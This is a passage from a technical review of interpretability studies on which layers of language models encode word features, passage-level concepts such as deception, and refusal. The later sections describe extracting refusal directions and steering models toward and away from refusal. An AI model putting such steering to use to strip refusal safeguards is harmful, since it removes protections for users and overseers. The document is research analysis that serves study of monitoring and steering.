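Both extraction methods that supplied context made every feature easier to predict than isolated words did, raising median selectivity by 0.112. The curves from isolated words were sharper and peaked later, while those from words in context were flatter and stayed at 80 to 90% of their maximum through much of the network. Tikhomirova and Wulff conclude that changing the extraction method matters about as much as changing the model or architecture.

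In a decoder, the template can't add information about the particular word, because the text before the word is always the same and the question mark after it can't affect the word's vector. The gain must come from how the model processes a word inside a sentence. Averaging a word's vectors over real sentences does add information, because "funeral" often appears near other sad words and attention can carry their meaning into the vector for "funeral". A probe for valence may therefore partly measure where the model mixes in context.

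Scoring by selectivity can also change which layer looks best for a feature. R² with shuffled values ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, so subtracting it always raised the score, especially where the probe had overfitted most. In the encoders, 30% of the best layers by plain R² were in the last fifth of the network, but only 7% of the best layers by selectivity were. In the decoders, both figures were below 1%, so the finding that late layers are poor places to probe is more secure there.

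### Why a shared order doesn't give a layer

To compare models, Tikhomirova and Wulff ranked the 58 features by centre of mass in each model and calculated Spearman correlations between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. With averaged vectors, every pair of models had a correlation above 0.30, and pairs within the same architectural class reached above 0.70.

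If the positions are roughly normally distributed, two models with a correlation of 0.30 place a pair of features in the same order around 60% of the time. At a correlation of 0.70, they do so around 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The order is therefore partly shared, but many pairs are reversed from one model to another.

The features also overlap. Ten of them measure frequency and five more count how many documents contain a word, so a difference in how a model processes common words affects all fifteen at once. The correlations held when Tikhomirova and Wulff left out the frequency and semantic-diversity features, which removed all fifteen. But familiarity, age of acquisition and recognition speed also vary with frequency, so the remaining 42 features are still far from independent.

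Even a perfect correlation would fit all three anchoring rules. Suppose three features have their centres at layers 4, 10 and 16 of a 24-layer model. In a 64-layer model, the rules predict:

| Feature (invented positions) | Input-anchored | Proportional | Output-anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 4 | 11 | 44 |
| Concreteness | 10 | 27 | 50 |
| Valence | 16 | 43 | 56 |

The order is the same in every column, so the rank correlation is 1 whichever rule is true. The mixed rule preserves the order too. Features can change places only if they follow different rules with no common pattern. A shared order counts against that hypothesis but doesn't help us choose among the others. The same limit applies to the order of seventeen behavioural and semantic concepts that other researchers tracked through 29 models.

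Expressing the centres as fractions of depth doesn't help, because dividing every layer number in a model by the same total leaves the ranking unchanged. A test of position would have to track each feature separately across models. The five decoders have four different depths (24, 40, 62 and 64 layers), which would be enough to fit a line for each feature, although the models also differ in architecture and training. Tikhomirova and Wulff note that individual features vary in absolute position while the overall order persists.

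Depth probably doesn't explain why the order of features differs between encoders and decoders. The decoders formed one cluster even though their depths vary, and one of them has 24 layers, the same number as the encoders. Someone searching a new model might use the order to look for valence after frequency, but couldn't use it to choose a starting layer.

### Features with no order, or with two peaks

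Relations between words are harder to order by layer. In all three models that Diera and Scherp probed, antonymy was the easiest relation to read at its best layer and synonymy the hardest, but the order of the peak layers was not consistent across models. The confidence intervals for the peaks were wide, so a weak shared order is still possible.

*Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) used short texts to compare simple and complex information. Probes used texts such as "An apple" to predict features of the object, such as whether it is edible. They used pairs such as "A church and organ" to predict whether the objects are related, and sets of four objects to predict whether an analogy is valid. In the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B, object features peaked in layers 2 to 7, relations in layers 8 to 12 and analogies in layers 10 to 15.

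That looks like a steady progression from simple to complex. But in the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B, relations and analogies both peaked twice. We can use the smaller model's peaks to predict the larger one's:

| | Relations | Analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Input-anchored prediction | 8–12 | 10–15 |
| Proportional prediction | 23–34 | 29–43 |
| Output-anchored prediction | 60–64 | 62–67 |
| Observed peaks | 12–16 and 25–33 | 12–16 and 25–33 |

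The first peak is close to the input-anchored prediction, and the second overlaps the proportional one. A study that recorded only the layer with the highest value could have supported either rule, depending on which peak was slightly taller. Both peaks are far from the output-anchored prediction.

The two peaks were clearer in the updates that attention and the MLP write to the residual stream than in the stream itself. The datasets were also small, with only sixty word pairs in the relatedness test and fifty basic analogies. Still, the double peak appeared in all four experiments on relations and analogies in the larger model, and in none of those on the smaller one.

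Object features in the smaller model had a different double pattern, becoming harder to read after layer 7 and then recovering somewhat in the last few layers. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, found a similar pattern in Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a vector as a few active features from a learned list. Features learned from layers 0 and 2 were active near the input, faded in the middle and partly returned at the output.

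The fading in Pythia could be an artefact, because Sawmya and colleagues applied features from one layer to vectors from other layers, and the coordinates change with depth. Bogdan avoided this problem by training a new probe at every layer. The curve still fell and then rose, so its centre of mass could land in the trough.

The layer where information appears also depends on which token is probed. When Bogdan added about 100 words of unrelated text after the objects and probed the last word, the information appeared in later layers. Putting the same text before the objects had virtually no effect on accuracy. The extra depth therefore seems to come from carrying the information forward to a later token. Two studies could find the same relation at different layers because one probes the objects and the other probes the end of the prompt.

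### Concepts that are readable before the first layer

Some concepts may have no meaningful depth. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) studied 175 concepts, including animals, emotions and professions, in four models with 32, 32, 34 and 64 layers. They defined each concept by a list of 50 tokens and ran every token through the model on its own. At each layer, they looked for single entries of the residual vector whose sign separated the listed tokens from the rest of the vocabulary.

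The average score of the best entry stayed between 0.848 and 0.915 at every layer of every model, and 98 to 100% of the concepts passed the threshold at every depth. Because the scores varied so little across layers, it means little which layer scored highest. That was layer 19 in one 32-layer model and layer 11 in the other. This eight-layer gap is larger than the rules would predict for many pairs of models with different depths.

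Trained models contain this structure. When Nalagatla and colleagues repeated the search in three models with random weights, no concepts passed the threshold in two of them and 11 passed in the third. But the structure doesn't depend on the layers above the input, because combining the signs of many entries separated the concepts almost perfectly in the token vectors, before any layer had run. "Dog" is an animal word in nearly any context, so the table of token vectors can store that fact.

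Discovery without labels did give different results at different depths. Nalagatla and colleagues took a fixed set of tokens, grouped those with similar sign patterns, and counted the groups at each layer. In all four models the count was high near the input, lowest at 22 to 33% of depth, and higher again later. That range covers layers 7 to 11 in the three shallower models and layers 14 to 21 in the 64-layer model. In the 64-layer model, a dip at a fixed distance from the input would still have been at layers 7 to 11, and a dip at a fixed distance from the output would have been around layer 40.

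This is better evidence for the proportional rule than any of the flat detection curves. However, it shows where the grouping of tokens changes, not where any one concept sits, and only one of the models is much deeper than the others.

### Surface cues and control tasks

A probe can also detect more abstract concepts in whole sentences from the token vectors alone. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built pairs of texts with similar sentence structures, in which only one text expressed a concept such as ambition. One pair was "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and "I need the followers to see this". In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the average of the input token vectors detected ambition with 87% accuracy. Those vectors contain no information about how the words fit together, so the probe must have relied on which words were present, perhaps "aim"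 and "reach".

A probe on the last token reached 92% at layer 32, so on short texts like these the whole network did only about five percentage points better than a simple average of the words.

Surface cues can make a concept look input-anchored. Before the first layer, the last token's vector contains nothing about the rest of the sentence, and the ambition probe was close to chance. One layer of attention can add information about the other words, and after layer 1 accuracy was 81% in Llama-3-8B, 84% in the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B and 69% in the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B. With an onset threshold of 65%, ambition would appear at layer 1 in all three, even if the models combined the words into a fuller representation much later.

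Different control tasks rule out different explanations for a high probe score. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels, and on vectors from random input tokens, then tested them on the original data. Accuracy fell to about 50%. This result is almost guaranteed, because shuffled labels carry almost no information about the real ones. Even if a probe relied entirely on the word "aim", its accuracy would also fall to 50% under this control. The control can reveal a faulty evaluation, but it can't show that the model inferred ambition from the meaning of the sentence.

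They also shrank the probe from 4,096 parameters to 40, and it still reached at least 75% in three layers of Llama-3-8B. That makes it less likely that the large probe's results came mostly from the probe learning the task itself, but a small probe can use surface cues too.

Li and Subramani used a more demanding control. They gave each word form a random label, so that "walk" and "walked" might belong to unrelated classes, and measured how well a probe could learn those labels. A probe can do well on this task just by recognising word forms. For dictionary words, probes did about as well on the random labels as on the real ones, so their high early accuracy is little evidence that the model groups "walk" with "walked". For inflection, accuracy was 0.4 to 0.6 higher on the real labels than on the random ones.

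Tikhomirova and Wulff tested their probes on words outside the training set, where memorising word forms doesn't help, so their shuffled values can't detect surface cues in this way. The control measures overfitting, but it can't show whether a probe for age of acquisition detects that feature or something correlated with it, such as frequency.

Abdelwahab and colleagues tried to show that their concept probes detect more than word choice by writing 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences expressed ambition. Averaged over 50 stories, the output of the last-token probe rose during those sentences and fell afterwards, while a probe on the running average of all the words so far did not show this pattern. They took this as evidence that the model goes beyond a bag of words. But the running average fails because hundreds of irrelevant words dilute the signal, and the last-token probe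 could show the same rise and fall if the last token only collected cue words from the current sentence. A fairer baseline would average the input vectors over the current sentence alone. Subtracting its accuracy from the probe's at every layer would show where the model adds information that the words alone don't provide.

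## Seventeen concepts tracked through 29 models

Tikhomirova and Wulff probed for features of single words. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) followed 17 concepts that whole passages express, such as negation, plurality, sarcasm, urgency, deception and exfiltration (moving data out without permission). The 29 models had 6 to 48 layers, a wide enough range to test all three rules, but the results mostly show how much a concept's location depends on the way one defines it.

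The author is a security consultant who does this research independently. He set out the method in *The Concept Allocation Zone* and extended the tests in a validation paper, *Concept Encoding Strategies Across 28 Transformers*. The first two papers came out in May 2026, and in August he corrected both and withdrew several claims. All three papers rely on the same code and largely the same models, so agreement between them isn't independent replication.

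### The separation score

Each concept has 250 pairs of passages, except exfiltration, which has 249. The two passages in a pair share a topic and a style, but only one should express the concept. Fourteen language models from five companies wrote the passages, which are mostly 150 to 350 tokens long. Henry kept a pair only if every model that had contributed to it agreed on the label. He then ran the passages through each of the 29 models and saved the last token's residual vector after every layer.

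The separation score at layer ℓ compares the distance between the two groups of vectors with their spread:

S(ℓ) = ‖mean_A − mean_B‖ / √(½(tr Σ_A + tr Σ_B))

Here A and B are the passages with and without the concept, Σ is a group's covariance matrix, and tr Σ is the group's total variance, the sum of the variances of the vector's entries. If the means are 6 apart and the total variances are 8 and 10, then S is 6/√9, or 2. Without the division, S would tend to rise with depth simply because residual vectors get longer.

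Unlike a probe, the score needs no training, but it doesn't directly measure how well a classifier could tell the groups apart. It counts spread in every direction, while only spread along the direction a linear classifier uses affects that classifier. Suppose the vectors have two entries, the means are 2 apart along the first, and each group has a total variance of 4. S is then 1 however that variance is divided between the entries. If the variance is 1 along the first entry and 3 along the second, a threshold halfway between the means sorts 84% of normally distributed points correctly. Swapping the two variances lowers this to 72%. In real models a few entries often account for most of the variance, so S can change from layer to layer because of those entries alone.

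The passages are another source of error. Thirty-one people rated 180 of the pairs, and 66% passed. Fourteen concepts held up well, but none of the ten rated pairs for moral valence passed, because the passages meant to be neutral were morally bad. Causation and deception had a milder version of the same problem. The curve for deception may therefore partly show where a model distinguishes deception from honesty rather than from neutral text, which matters for detecting deception in ordinary text.

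### Peaks, valleys and regions

S often has several peaks when plotted against layer number. Henry's program places a boundary at the lowest point between each pair of neighbouring peaks. Each stretch between boundaries is a concept allocation zone, or region. The first region starts at the first layer and the last one ends at the last layer, so every layer belongs to exactly one region.

A peak counts if it stands out by at least 0.5% of the curve's maximum, and the program merges two regions if the valley between them is shallower than 3% of the maximum. Both thresholds are defaults, and *The Concept Allocation Zone* acknowledges that nobody has checked them against known concept boundaries.

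With these settings, Henry found 1,091 regions in the 493 combinations of concept and model, an average of 2.2 each. Only 113 combinations had a single region. In the 32-layer OPT-2.7B, for example, causation has peaks at layers 1, 4 and 23, so it has three locations in this model even when the instrument and token position are fixed.

Comparing models requires choosing a main region, and Henry's papers use two definitions. One takes the region with the tallest peak. The other takes the region with the highest score, which combines three factors:

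region score = (prominence / average S) × (1 + C at the peak / average C) × √(region width / number of layers)

Prominence is how far the peak rises above the higher of the two low points beside it. At a given layer, C is the share of the vectors' total variance that lies along a single direction.

The two definitions can place a concept's main region at opposite ends of a model. In an invented 32-layer model, S starts at 0.2, peaks at 0.9 at layer 6, dips to 0.8 at layer 22, peaks at 1.0 at layer 28 and ends at 0.95. The late peak is taller, but the curve barely falls after it, so its prominence is only 0.05. The early peak has a prominence of 0.1 and a region about twice as wide. If C is the same at both peaks, the early region has the higher score. The main region is then at 19% of depth by one definition and 88% by the other.

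Changing the data can have a similar effect. The first version of *The Concept Allocation Zone* put the main peak for credibility in GPT-2-XL at layer 29 of 48. After Henry rebuilt the dataset, the peak was at layer 45.

### Whether the concepts keep the same order

In the validation paper, the depth of the tallest peak, averaged over models, ranged from 21.4% for specificity to 81.0% for exfiltration. Grammatical concepts tended to peak earlier than behavioural ones. These averages can fall at depths where no model has a peak.

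To measure how far models agree on the order, *The Concept Allocation Zone* uses Kendall's tau, which is the share of concept pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The paper compares each model's ranking with the average ranking across models and reports the median:

| Concepts | Definition of main region | Models | Median tau | Pairs in the same order |
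|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Highest score | 29 | 0.05 | 11 of 21 |
| 7 | Tallest peak | 29 | 0.43 | 15 of 21 |
| 17 | Tallest peak | 28 | 0.404 | About 70% |

The seven concepts are credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. The paper treats 0.05 as its main result because the region score is its official definition. It concludes that its data don't support a shared order. Only 17 of the 29 models had a positive tau, which could easily happen by chance.

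The figures 0.05 and 0.404 use different definitions, so the difference between them doesn't show that adding ten concepts revealed an order. When both analyses use the tallest peak, the results for seven and 17 concepts are nearly the same, although the passages also differ (Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone wrote the passages for the seven-concept analysis). The evidence therefore supports a moderate shared order of tallest peaks, similar to the partly shared order of word features, but not a shared order of highest-scoring regions.

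GPT-2-XL shows why the ranking is fragile. By region score, five of its seven main peaks are at layers 21 to 25, so almost half the concept pairs are at most four layers apart. Changing the passages can move a peak by about that much. Using four of the models, the validation paper compared passages written by one model with passages written by fourteen. The order of broad categories stayed the same, but the median shift for a concept was about 9.4 percentage points of depth, or 4.5 layers in a 48-layer model.

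The order also changes if we rank concepts by where their main region ends instead of where it peaks. Exfiltration has the deepest peak of the 17 concepts, but Henry ranks it twelfth by the layer after its main region. Certainty ranks in the middle by its peak and second-deepest by the layer after its main region.

As with the word features, a shared order can't distinguish the three anchoring rules. The corpus could provide a better test because its models have ten different depths, enough to fit a separate line for each concept. But the papers report depth as a percentage averaged over models, which assumes the proportional rule instead of testing it. Henry has published the activations, so other researchers could fit those lines.

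### The Pythia size series

The corpus includes eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The first version of *Geometric Evolution Maps* reported that concepts move deeper as these models get larger. The corrected version withdraws this, because the direction of the trend depends on which region one counts. Henry measured the depth fraction of the "handoff layer", the first layer after a region, and averaged it over the 17 concepts:

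| Region counted | Pythia-70M (6 layers) | Pythia-12B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Shallowest | 0.627 | 0.412 |
| Average of all regions | 0.730 | 0.681 |
| Highest-scoring | 0.725 | 0.874 |
| Deepest | 0.833 | 0.972 |

The last row depends only on how many layers a model has, so it contains no information about concepts. The deepest region always ends at the final layer, and since no layer follows it, the program uses the final layer as the handoff. Counting from 0, that is layer 5 in a 6-layer model and layer 35 in a 36-layer model, which gives 5/6 = 0.833 and 35/36 = 0.972.

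The same rule affects the other rows. When a concept has only one region, that region is also its shallowest, so its handoff is at the final layer. Two of the 17 concepts in Pythia-6.9B have only one region, and leaving them out would lower the model's shallowest-region average from 0.331 to about 0.25.

The remaining variation is too large to reveal a scaling rule. Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B both have 32 layers, but their shallowest-region averages are 0.467 and 0.331, more than four layers apart. Larger Pythia models also aren't always deeper, since Pythia-1B has fewer layers than Pythia-410M. The handoff layer is also hard to locate consistently. When Henry split the passage pairs in half and ran the program on each set, it found the same layer only 55% of the time.

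Across all 29 models, 45% of the regions end at the final layer because the program puts their boundary there. Comparing these endpoints across models would therefore support the output-anchored rule regardless of how the models behaved.

### Concept directions that rotate

A monitor needs a direction as well as a layer. Henry calculated the difference-of-means direction at every layer, then compared the directions at the first and last layers of each region by the absolute value of their cosine. A value of 1 means the direction hasn't changed, and 0 means the two directions are at right angles.

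This entry-exit cosine averaged 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. It was below 0.5 in 91.5% of concept-model pairs and below 0.1 in 15.4%. Model averages ranged from 0.103 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.489 in Qwen2.5-3B.

Noise can't easily explain a change this large. When Henry estimated the same direction separately from each half of the passage pairs, the two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970 across seven models. He measured this at the peak, where the signal is strongest, so the baseline for a region's first layer is probably lower, but it is unlikely to be close to 0.285.

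The 0.285 figure depends on how the program divides the layers. Regions with more layers tended to have lower cosines (correlation −0.53), so settings that produced narrower regions would make the rotation look smaller. The largest change between neighbouring layers is less sensitive to this. On average, the cosine across that step was only 0.62.

A low cosine doesn't prove that the earlier direction no longer works. Because layers add to the residual stream, the difference between the two groups at the end of a region is the difference at the start plus whatever the region's layers contributed. If they contribute a difference at right angles to the original and 3.4 times as long, the cosine falls to 0.285 while the original difference remains intact. A monitor that used the earlier direction would then still work, unless the layers had also added a lot of unrelated variation along it. The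 monitor would fail if the layers had erased the original difference, but the entry-exit cosine would be the same.

The safest response is to re-estimate the direction at whichever layer the monitor will use. Henry did this in six models at both the peak and the handoff layer, then tested the directions on held-out passages. The two layers were about equally good for reading the concept. Their average areas under the ROC curve differed by less than 0.01, which was not statistically significant.

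Reusing a direction is riskier. Among regions that ended before the final layer, the direction at the end of a region had an average cosine of 0.828 with the direction one layer later. Henry also mentions a pilot on steering sentiment in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the deep region, a single fixed direction had almost no effect, while directions that changed from layer to layer had the strongest effect he observed. The pilot covered one concept in one model, and nobody independently checked whether the steered text was coherent.

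A concept with two peaks also has a different direction at each. In 34 such cases, *The Concept Allocation Zone* reports average cosines between the two directions of 0.12 to 0.41 per concept, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. Perhaps the early peak reflects word choice and the late one reflects meaning. Henry had predicted that the early direction would be closer to the token vectors of related words, such as "reliable" for credibility, but both directions were almost at right angles to those vectors. The early peak could still reflect word choice, because the first few layers may already have re-expressed the words in other coordinates.

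### Removing a direction at different layers

Henry removed these directions to test whether they matter to later computation. He replaced each residual vector h at the chosen layer with h − (h·u)u, where u is the concept direction scaled to length one, and measured how much separation was left at the final layer. Across 472 combinations, removing the concept direction at the handoff layer reduced the final separation by an average of 66.3%, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. In every combination, removing the concept direction reduced the separation more than removing any of the ten random directions.

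This is an easy test to pass. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction barely overlaps with anything, so removing it should do almost nothing. Henry had also excluded the 21 combinations in which removing the concept direction didn't reduce separation, most of them in two GPT-2 models. The test is also partly circular, because S measures the distance between the group averages, and removing the concept direction eliminates most or all of that distance at the chosen layer by design. The test does show that later layers usually don't restore all of it.

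The choice of layer mattered less than it first appeared. Removing directions at handoff layers worked better than removing them at peaks in 341 of the 493 combinations, but handoff layers come later, which leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. When Henry removed the same number of directions at other layers of similar depth, the handoff layers worked better in only 263 combinations (53%), which is no better than chance. The first version reported a clear advantage over layers at matched depth, but its control removed one direction while the main test removed one for every region.

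Measuring separation at the final layer therefore favours late interventions, just as scoring a lens by its agreement with the output favours late layers. Henry tested 42 cases with more than one region across three models. Removal at the deepest region had the largest effect in 40 of them.

*The Concept Allocation Zone* distinguishes redundant from sparse encoding. In the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT families, the encoding is redundant. The concept direction persists through later layers, and removing it works about equally well at any layer after the concept has formed. Henry had predicted that the middle of a region would be the best place to intervene, but in these families the best place was after the region, because removing the direction there did the least damage to the model's other abilities. In the Qwen and Gemma families, the encoding is sparse, and the effect of removal depends more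 on the layer.

If redundant encoding is real, one can intervene in those families at any layer from where the concept forms to near the output. The first of these layers might follow one of the scaling rules, but there would be no single best layer to predict.

The evidence for the second pattern is weaker because it comes partly from Gemma 2. Henry found that two estimates of the same direction in Gemma-2-2B had a cosine of only 0.760, so 250 pairs aren't enough to estimate the direction reliably. Removing the estimated direction left a probe's score at about 0.95, whereas the same procedure in GPT-2 lowered it from 0.995 to 0.64. The Gemma experiments can't show that the layer matters if the intervention doesn't remove the concept. That leaves Qwen as the main example of sparse encoding.

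The cause of the difference is also unclear. *The Concept Allocation Zone* notes that the models in the redundant group are older and says they use absolute position encodings, but Pythia uses rotary ones, like the newer models. No one has shown that a concept's separation curve can predict which pattern a new model will follow.

The May versions also linked the benefit of the handoff layer to a model's attention type. In *Enter The Concept Allocation Zone (CAZ)*, Henry reported that this layer did at least as well as the peak in 78.3% of trials for models with standard multi-head attention, but in only 47.1% for models with grouped-query attention, a variant that saves memory. The difference was no longer statistically significant after he added six models and remeasured the original ones.

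All these tests measure separation inside the model rather than what the model does. In a pilot for the validation paper, removing concept directions at a single layer affected next-token predictions, and in 27 of 28 models the effect was specific to the concept direction. But removing them at the layer where S is highest had no more effect than removing them at a matched control layer. That layer may be a good place to read a concept, but these experiments give no reason to expect it to be the best place to change the model's behaviour.

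## Refusal and other behaviours: the layers where steering works

Steering experiments measure what the model does, unlike Henry's main tests. Researchers steer at one layer, record how much the model's behaviour changes, and repeat this at other layers. The behaviour measured most often is refusal, in which a chat model declines a harmful request. Refusal comes largely from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

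### Why the best steering layer isn't the best reading layer

A probe needs only the vector at its own layer, but a steering vector has to work through every layer that follows. If we add a vector v after layer ℓ of a model with L layers, then:

change in the last residual vector = v + changes that v causes in what layers ℓ + 1 to L add

If we add v at the last layer, the second term is zero, so v can only raise or lower the scores of particular words. For example, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, 2026) trained a separate steering vector for each layer of two models to improve their answers to maths problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last layer's vector mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt gave about three-quarters of the vector's improvement.

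If we add v early, many later layers can act on it, but they may also cancel it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes this in a multilingual model. Adding a harm-detection direction at layer 10 made refusal words more likely at that layer, but the effect faded within about two layers. By layer 18, refusal words were no more likely than without steering. The same direction produced refusals when it was added throughout the generated answer, so a test of a single forward pass would have missed its effect.

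A steering vector must therefore be added early enough for later layers to act on it, and late enough to be in a format they can use. That format changes with depth. Sinii and colleagues followed their vectors through the network and found that the effect of an early vector soon became almost perpendicular to the vectors they had trained for later layers. By the end of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, vectors from every layer except the last produced similar changes, with cosines of at least 0.75. The last layer's vector produced a very different change, with a cosine of about 0.21 to the others.

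In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how later layers carry a refusal vector's effect to the output. In three models, about a tenth of the connections after the steering layer were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect. The vector acted mainly through the MLPs and the information that attention heads copied between tokens. It hardly changed which tokens the heads attended to, and freezing those attention patterns reduced steering performance by only 8.83%. In two of the models, refusal vectors trained by other methods at the same layer used largely the same connections, although the vectors pointed in quite different directions.

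None of this affects a probe, so the best layer can be very different for the two kinds of measurement. Okamoto and Sarti's probe read a partner's expertise best at layer 8 of an 80-layer model, where patching had almost no effect on the output. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, often found the best refusal directions at layers where the average vectors for harmful and harmless requests were nearly parallel. A probe might still separate the requests at those layers, but the two averages differ more at other layers.

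The best steering layer also depends on how the researchers made the vector. When Sinii and colleagues trained a separate vector for each layer, most layers worked at least somewhat. If steering with a difference-of-means vector peaks sharply at one layer, that may be because the method produces a good vector there, rather than because the model is easiest to influence there.

Steering strength also complicates the comparison. Adding a steering vector of length 2 changes a residual vector of length 20 by 10%, but a residual vector of length 100 by only 2%. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) reports this ratio so that readers can compare strengths across layers and models. But Raj's search for the best layer doesn't hold the ratio constant, so a layer may come out best partly because the added vector was relatively large there.

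### Refusal in three sizes of Llama 2

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, compared chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each question paired a harmful request with two answers, one refusing and one complying. Using contrastive activation addition, they averaged the difference between the vectors for the two answers, then added or subtracted the result at each layer in turn. They measured how much this changed the probability of the refusing answer.

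Steering worked best at about 0.4 times the number of layers. Converting that fraction into layers, and using the smallest model to predict the other two, gives:

| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in model | 32 | 40 | 80 |
| Most effective layer (approximate) | 13 | 16 | 32 |
| Depth fraction | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Layers from the output | 19 | 24 | 48 |
| Input-anchored prediction | – | 13 | 13 |
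| Output-anchored prediction | – | 21 | 61 |

The proportional rule fits the three points, but they can't establish it firmly. In the 40-layer model, the fraction of 0.4 may be rounded from a peak at layer 14, only one layer from the input-anchored prediction, so this middle point is weak evidence against input-anchoring. Most of the evidence comes from the 70B model, where input-anchoring would put the peak at 0.16 of the depth and output-anchoring at 0.76, both far from 0.4. A mixed rule with four fixed layers at each end predicts peaks at layer 16 in the 40-layer model and layer 31 in the 70B model, which these data can't distinguish from plain proportionality.

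The peaks are somewhat uncertain. Steering towards refusal and steering away from it worked best two layers apart in the 7B model, one layer apart in the 13B model and at the same layer in the 70B model. Another sweep of the 7B model also gave a slightly different peak. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the researchers who developed contrastive activation addition found it worked best at layer 15 of Llama 2 7B.

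Ali and colleagues also found that the effect weakened with size. They fitted a curve to the peak effect y, with x as the number of parameters in billions:

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

This gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. Nearly all of the decline is between the 7B and 13B models. The data support a decline, but they don't show that it is exponential, because a curve with three adjustable constants can pass through almost any three points like these. Ali and colleagues suggest that the additional computation in larger models overwhelms the vector's effect. The vector might also have been smaller relative to the residual stream in the larger models.

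Siu and colleagues found that steering towards refusal worked less well in the larger models of two newer families. When steered, Llama 3.1 8B refused all the harmless test requests, but the 70B version refused only about 70%. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 7B model refused 79% and the 72B model refused 69%. Steering away from refusal remained highly effective in both larger models, so size doesn't make every kind of steering harder.

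### Refusal layers in other families

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched for refusal directions in 13 chat models, including the same three Llama 2 models. For those three, they selected layer 14 of 32 (a depth fraction of 0.44), layer 26 of 40 (0.65) and layer 21 of 80 (0.26). None of the three rules explains why the selected layer has a higher number in the 40-layer model than in the 80-layer one.

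The results differ partly because the two studies measured different things. Arditi and colleagues recorded the layer that supplied the direction, but their main selection test applied the direction throughout the model. They also selected just one direction from many layers and several token positions. If several directions are almost equally good, as we would expect where a concept is encoded redundantly, small differences in the score can move the selected layer a long way.

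Their results cover five families with at least two depths. Taking a smaller and a larger model from each, we can use the layer in the smaller one to predict the layer in the larger one:

| Models | Smaller model | Input-anchored | Proportional | Output-anchored | Selected in larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and 70B | 14 of 32 | 14 | 35 | 62 | 21 of 80 |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | 12 of 32 | 12 | 30 | 60 | 25 of 80 |
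| Gemma 2B and 7B | 10 of 18 | 10 | 16 | 20 | 14 of 28 |
| Yi 6B and 34B | 20 of 32 | 20 | 38 | 48 | 37 of 60 |
| Qwen 7B and 72B | 17 of 32 | 17 | 43 | 65 | 62 of 80 |

The proportional rule comes closest in Llama 3, Gemma and Yi. Llama 2 is closest to input-anchoring and Qwen to output-anchoring.

The Qwen result also shows how a search can have a depth rule built into it. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last 20% of layers because a direction near the output might only suppress specific words, such as the "I" in "I cannot". The reason is sensible, but the rule left only layers below 64 eligible in an 80-layer model. The output-anchored prediction for Qwen 72B was layer 65, so the search couldn't have selected it. It selected layer 62, one below the highest layer allowed.

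Because the exclusion is a share of depth, whether a layer at a fixed distance from the output is eligible depends on how many layers the model has. A direction ten layers from the end is eligible in a 32-layer model but not in an 80-layer one. If refusal were always ten layers from the end, the search would find it there in the smaller model but have to select an earlier layer in the larger one. This could make refusal's position look more proportional to depth than it is.

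COSMIC, the automatic method of Siu and colleagues, has the same exclusion. It finds the 10% of layers where the average vectors for harmful and harmless requests are least similar, then tests candidate directions from different layers and token positions. It chooses the direction that makes the vectors for harmless requests most resemble those for harmful requests at these comparison layers, and vice versa. COSMIC uses the comparison layers, rather than refusal words in the output, to judge whether steering has worked, but the direction itself can come from a different layer.

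With ordinary linear steering, COSMIC selected layer 10 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 25 of 80 in the 70B version, exactly as the proportional rule predicts. In Qwen2.5, it selected layer 15 of 28 in the 7B model and layer 49 of 80 in the 72B model. For the 72B model, the proportional prediction was layer 43 and the output-anchored prediction was layer 67, which the search again excluded.

Other methods selected different layers in the same models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the selected layers ranged from 25 to 41, depending on how the researchers chose and applied the direction. This 16-layer range is as large as the difference between the input-anchored and proportional predictions. An automatic method returns a layer even when none works well. In Gemma 2 27B, COSMIC selected layer 0 for linear steering, and the resulting direction had almost no effect on refusal.

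Cheng and colleagues found their best refusal vectors at layer 15 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B (a depth fraction of 0.58), layer 12 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B (0.43) and layer 20 of 36 in Qwen 3 8B (0.56). In Gemma 2 9B, COSMIC selected layer 23 of 42. Given the Gemma 2 2B result, the input-anchored rule predicts layer 15 for the 9B model, the proportional rule predicts layer 24 and the output-anchored rule predicts layer 31. The proportional rule is again the closest, although the comparison combines two studies.

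Comparisons across model families are much less informative. For linear steering, COSMIC selected layer 10 in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B and layer 15 in the 28-layer Qwen2.5 7B. Under any of the three rules, Qwen's layer number should be the same or lower because it is the shallower model. It is higher, so the model family evidently matters more here than a four-layer difference in depth.

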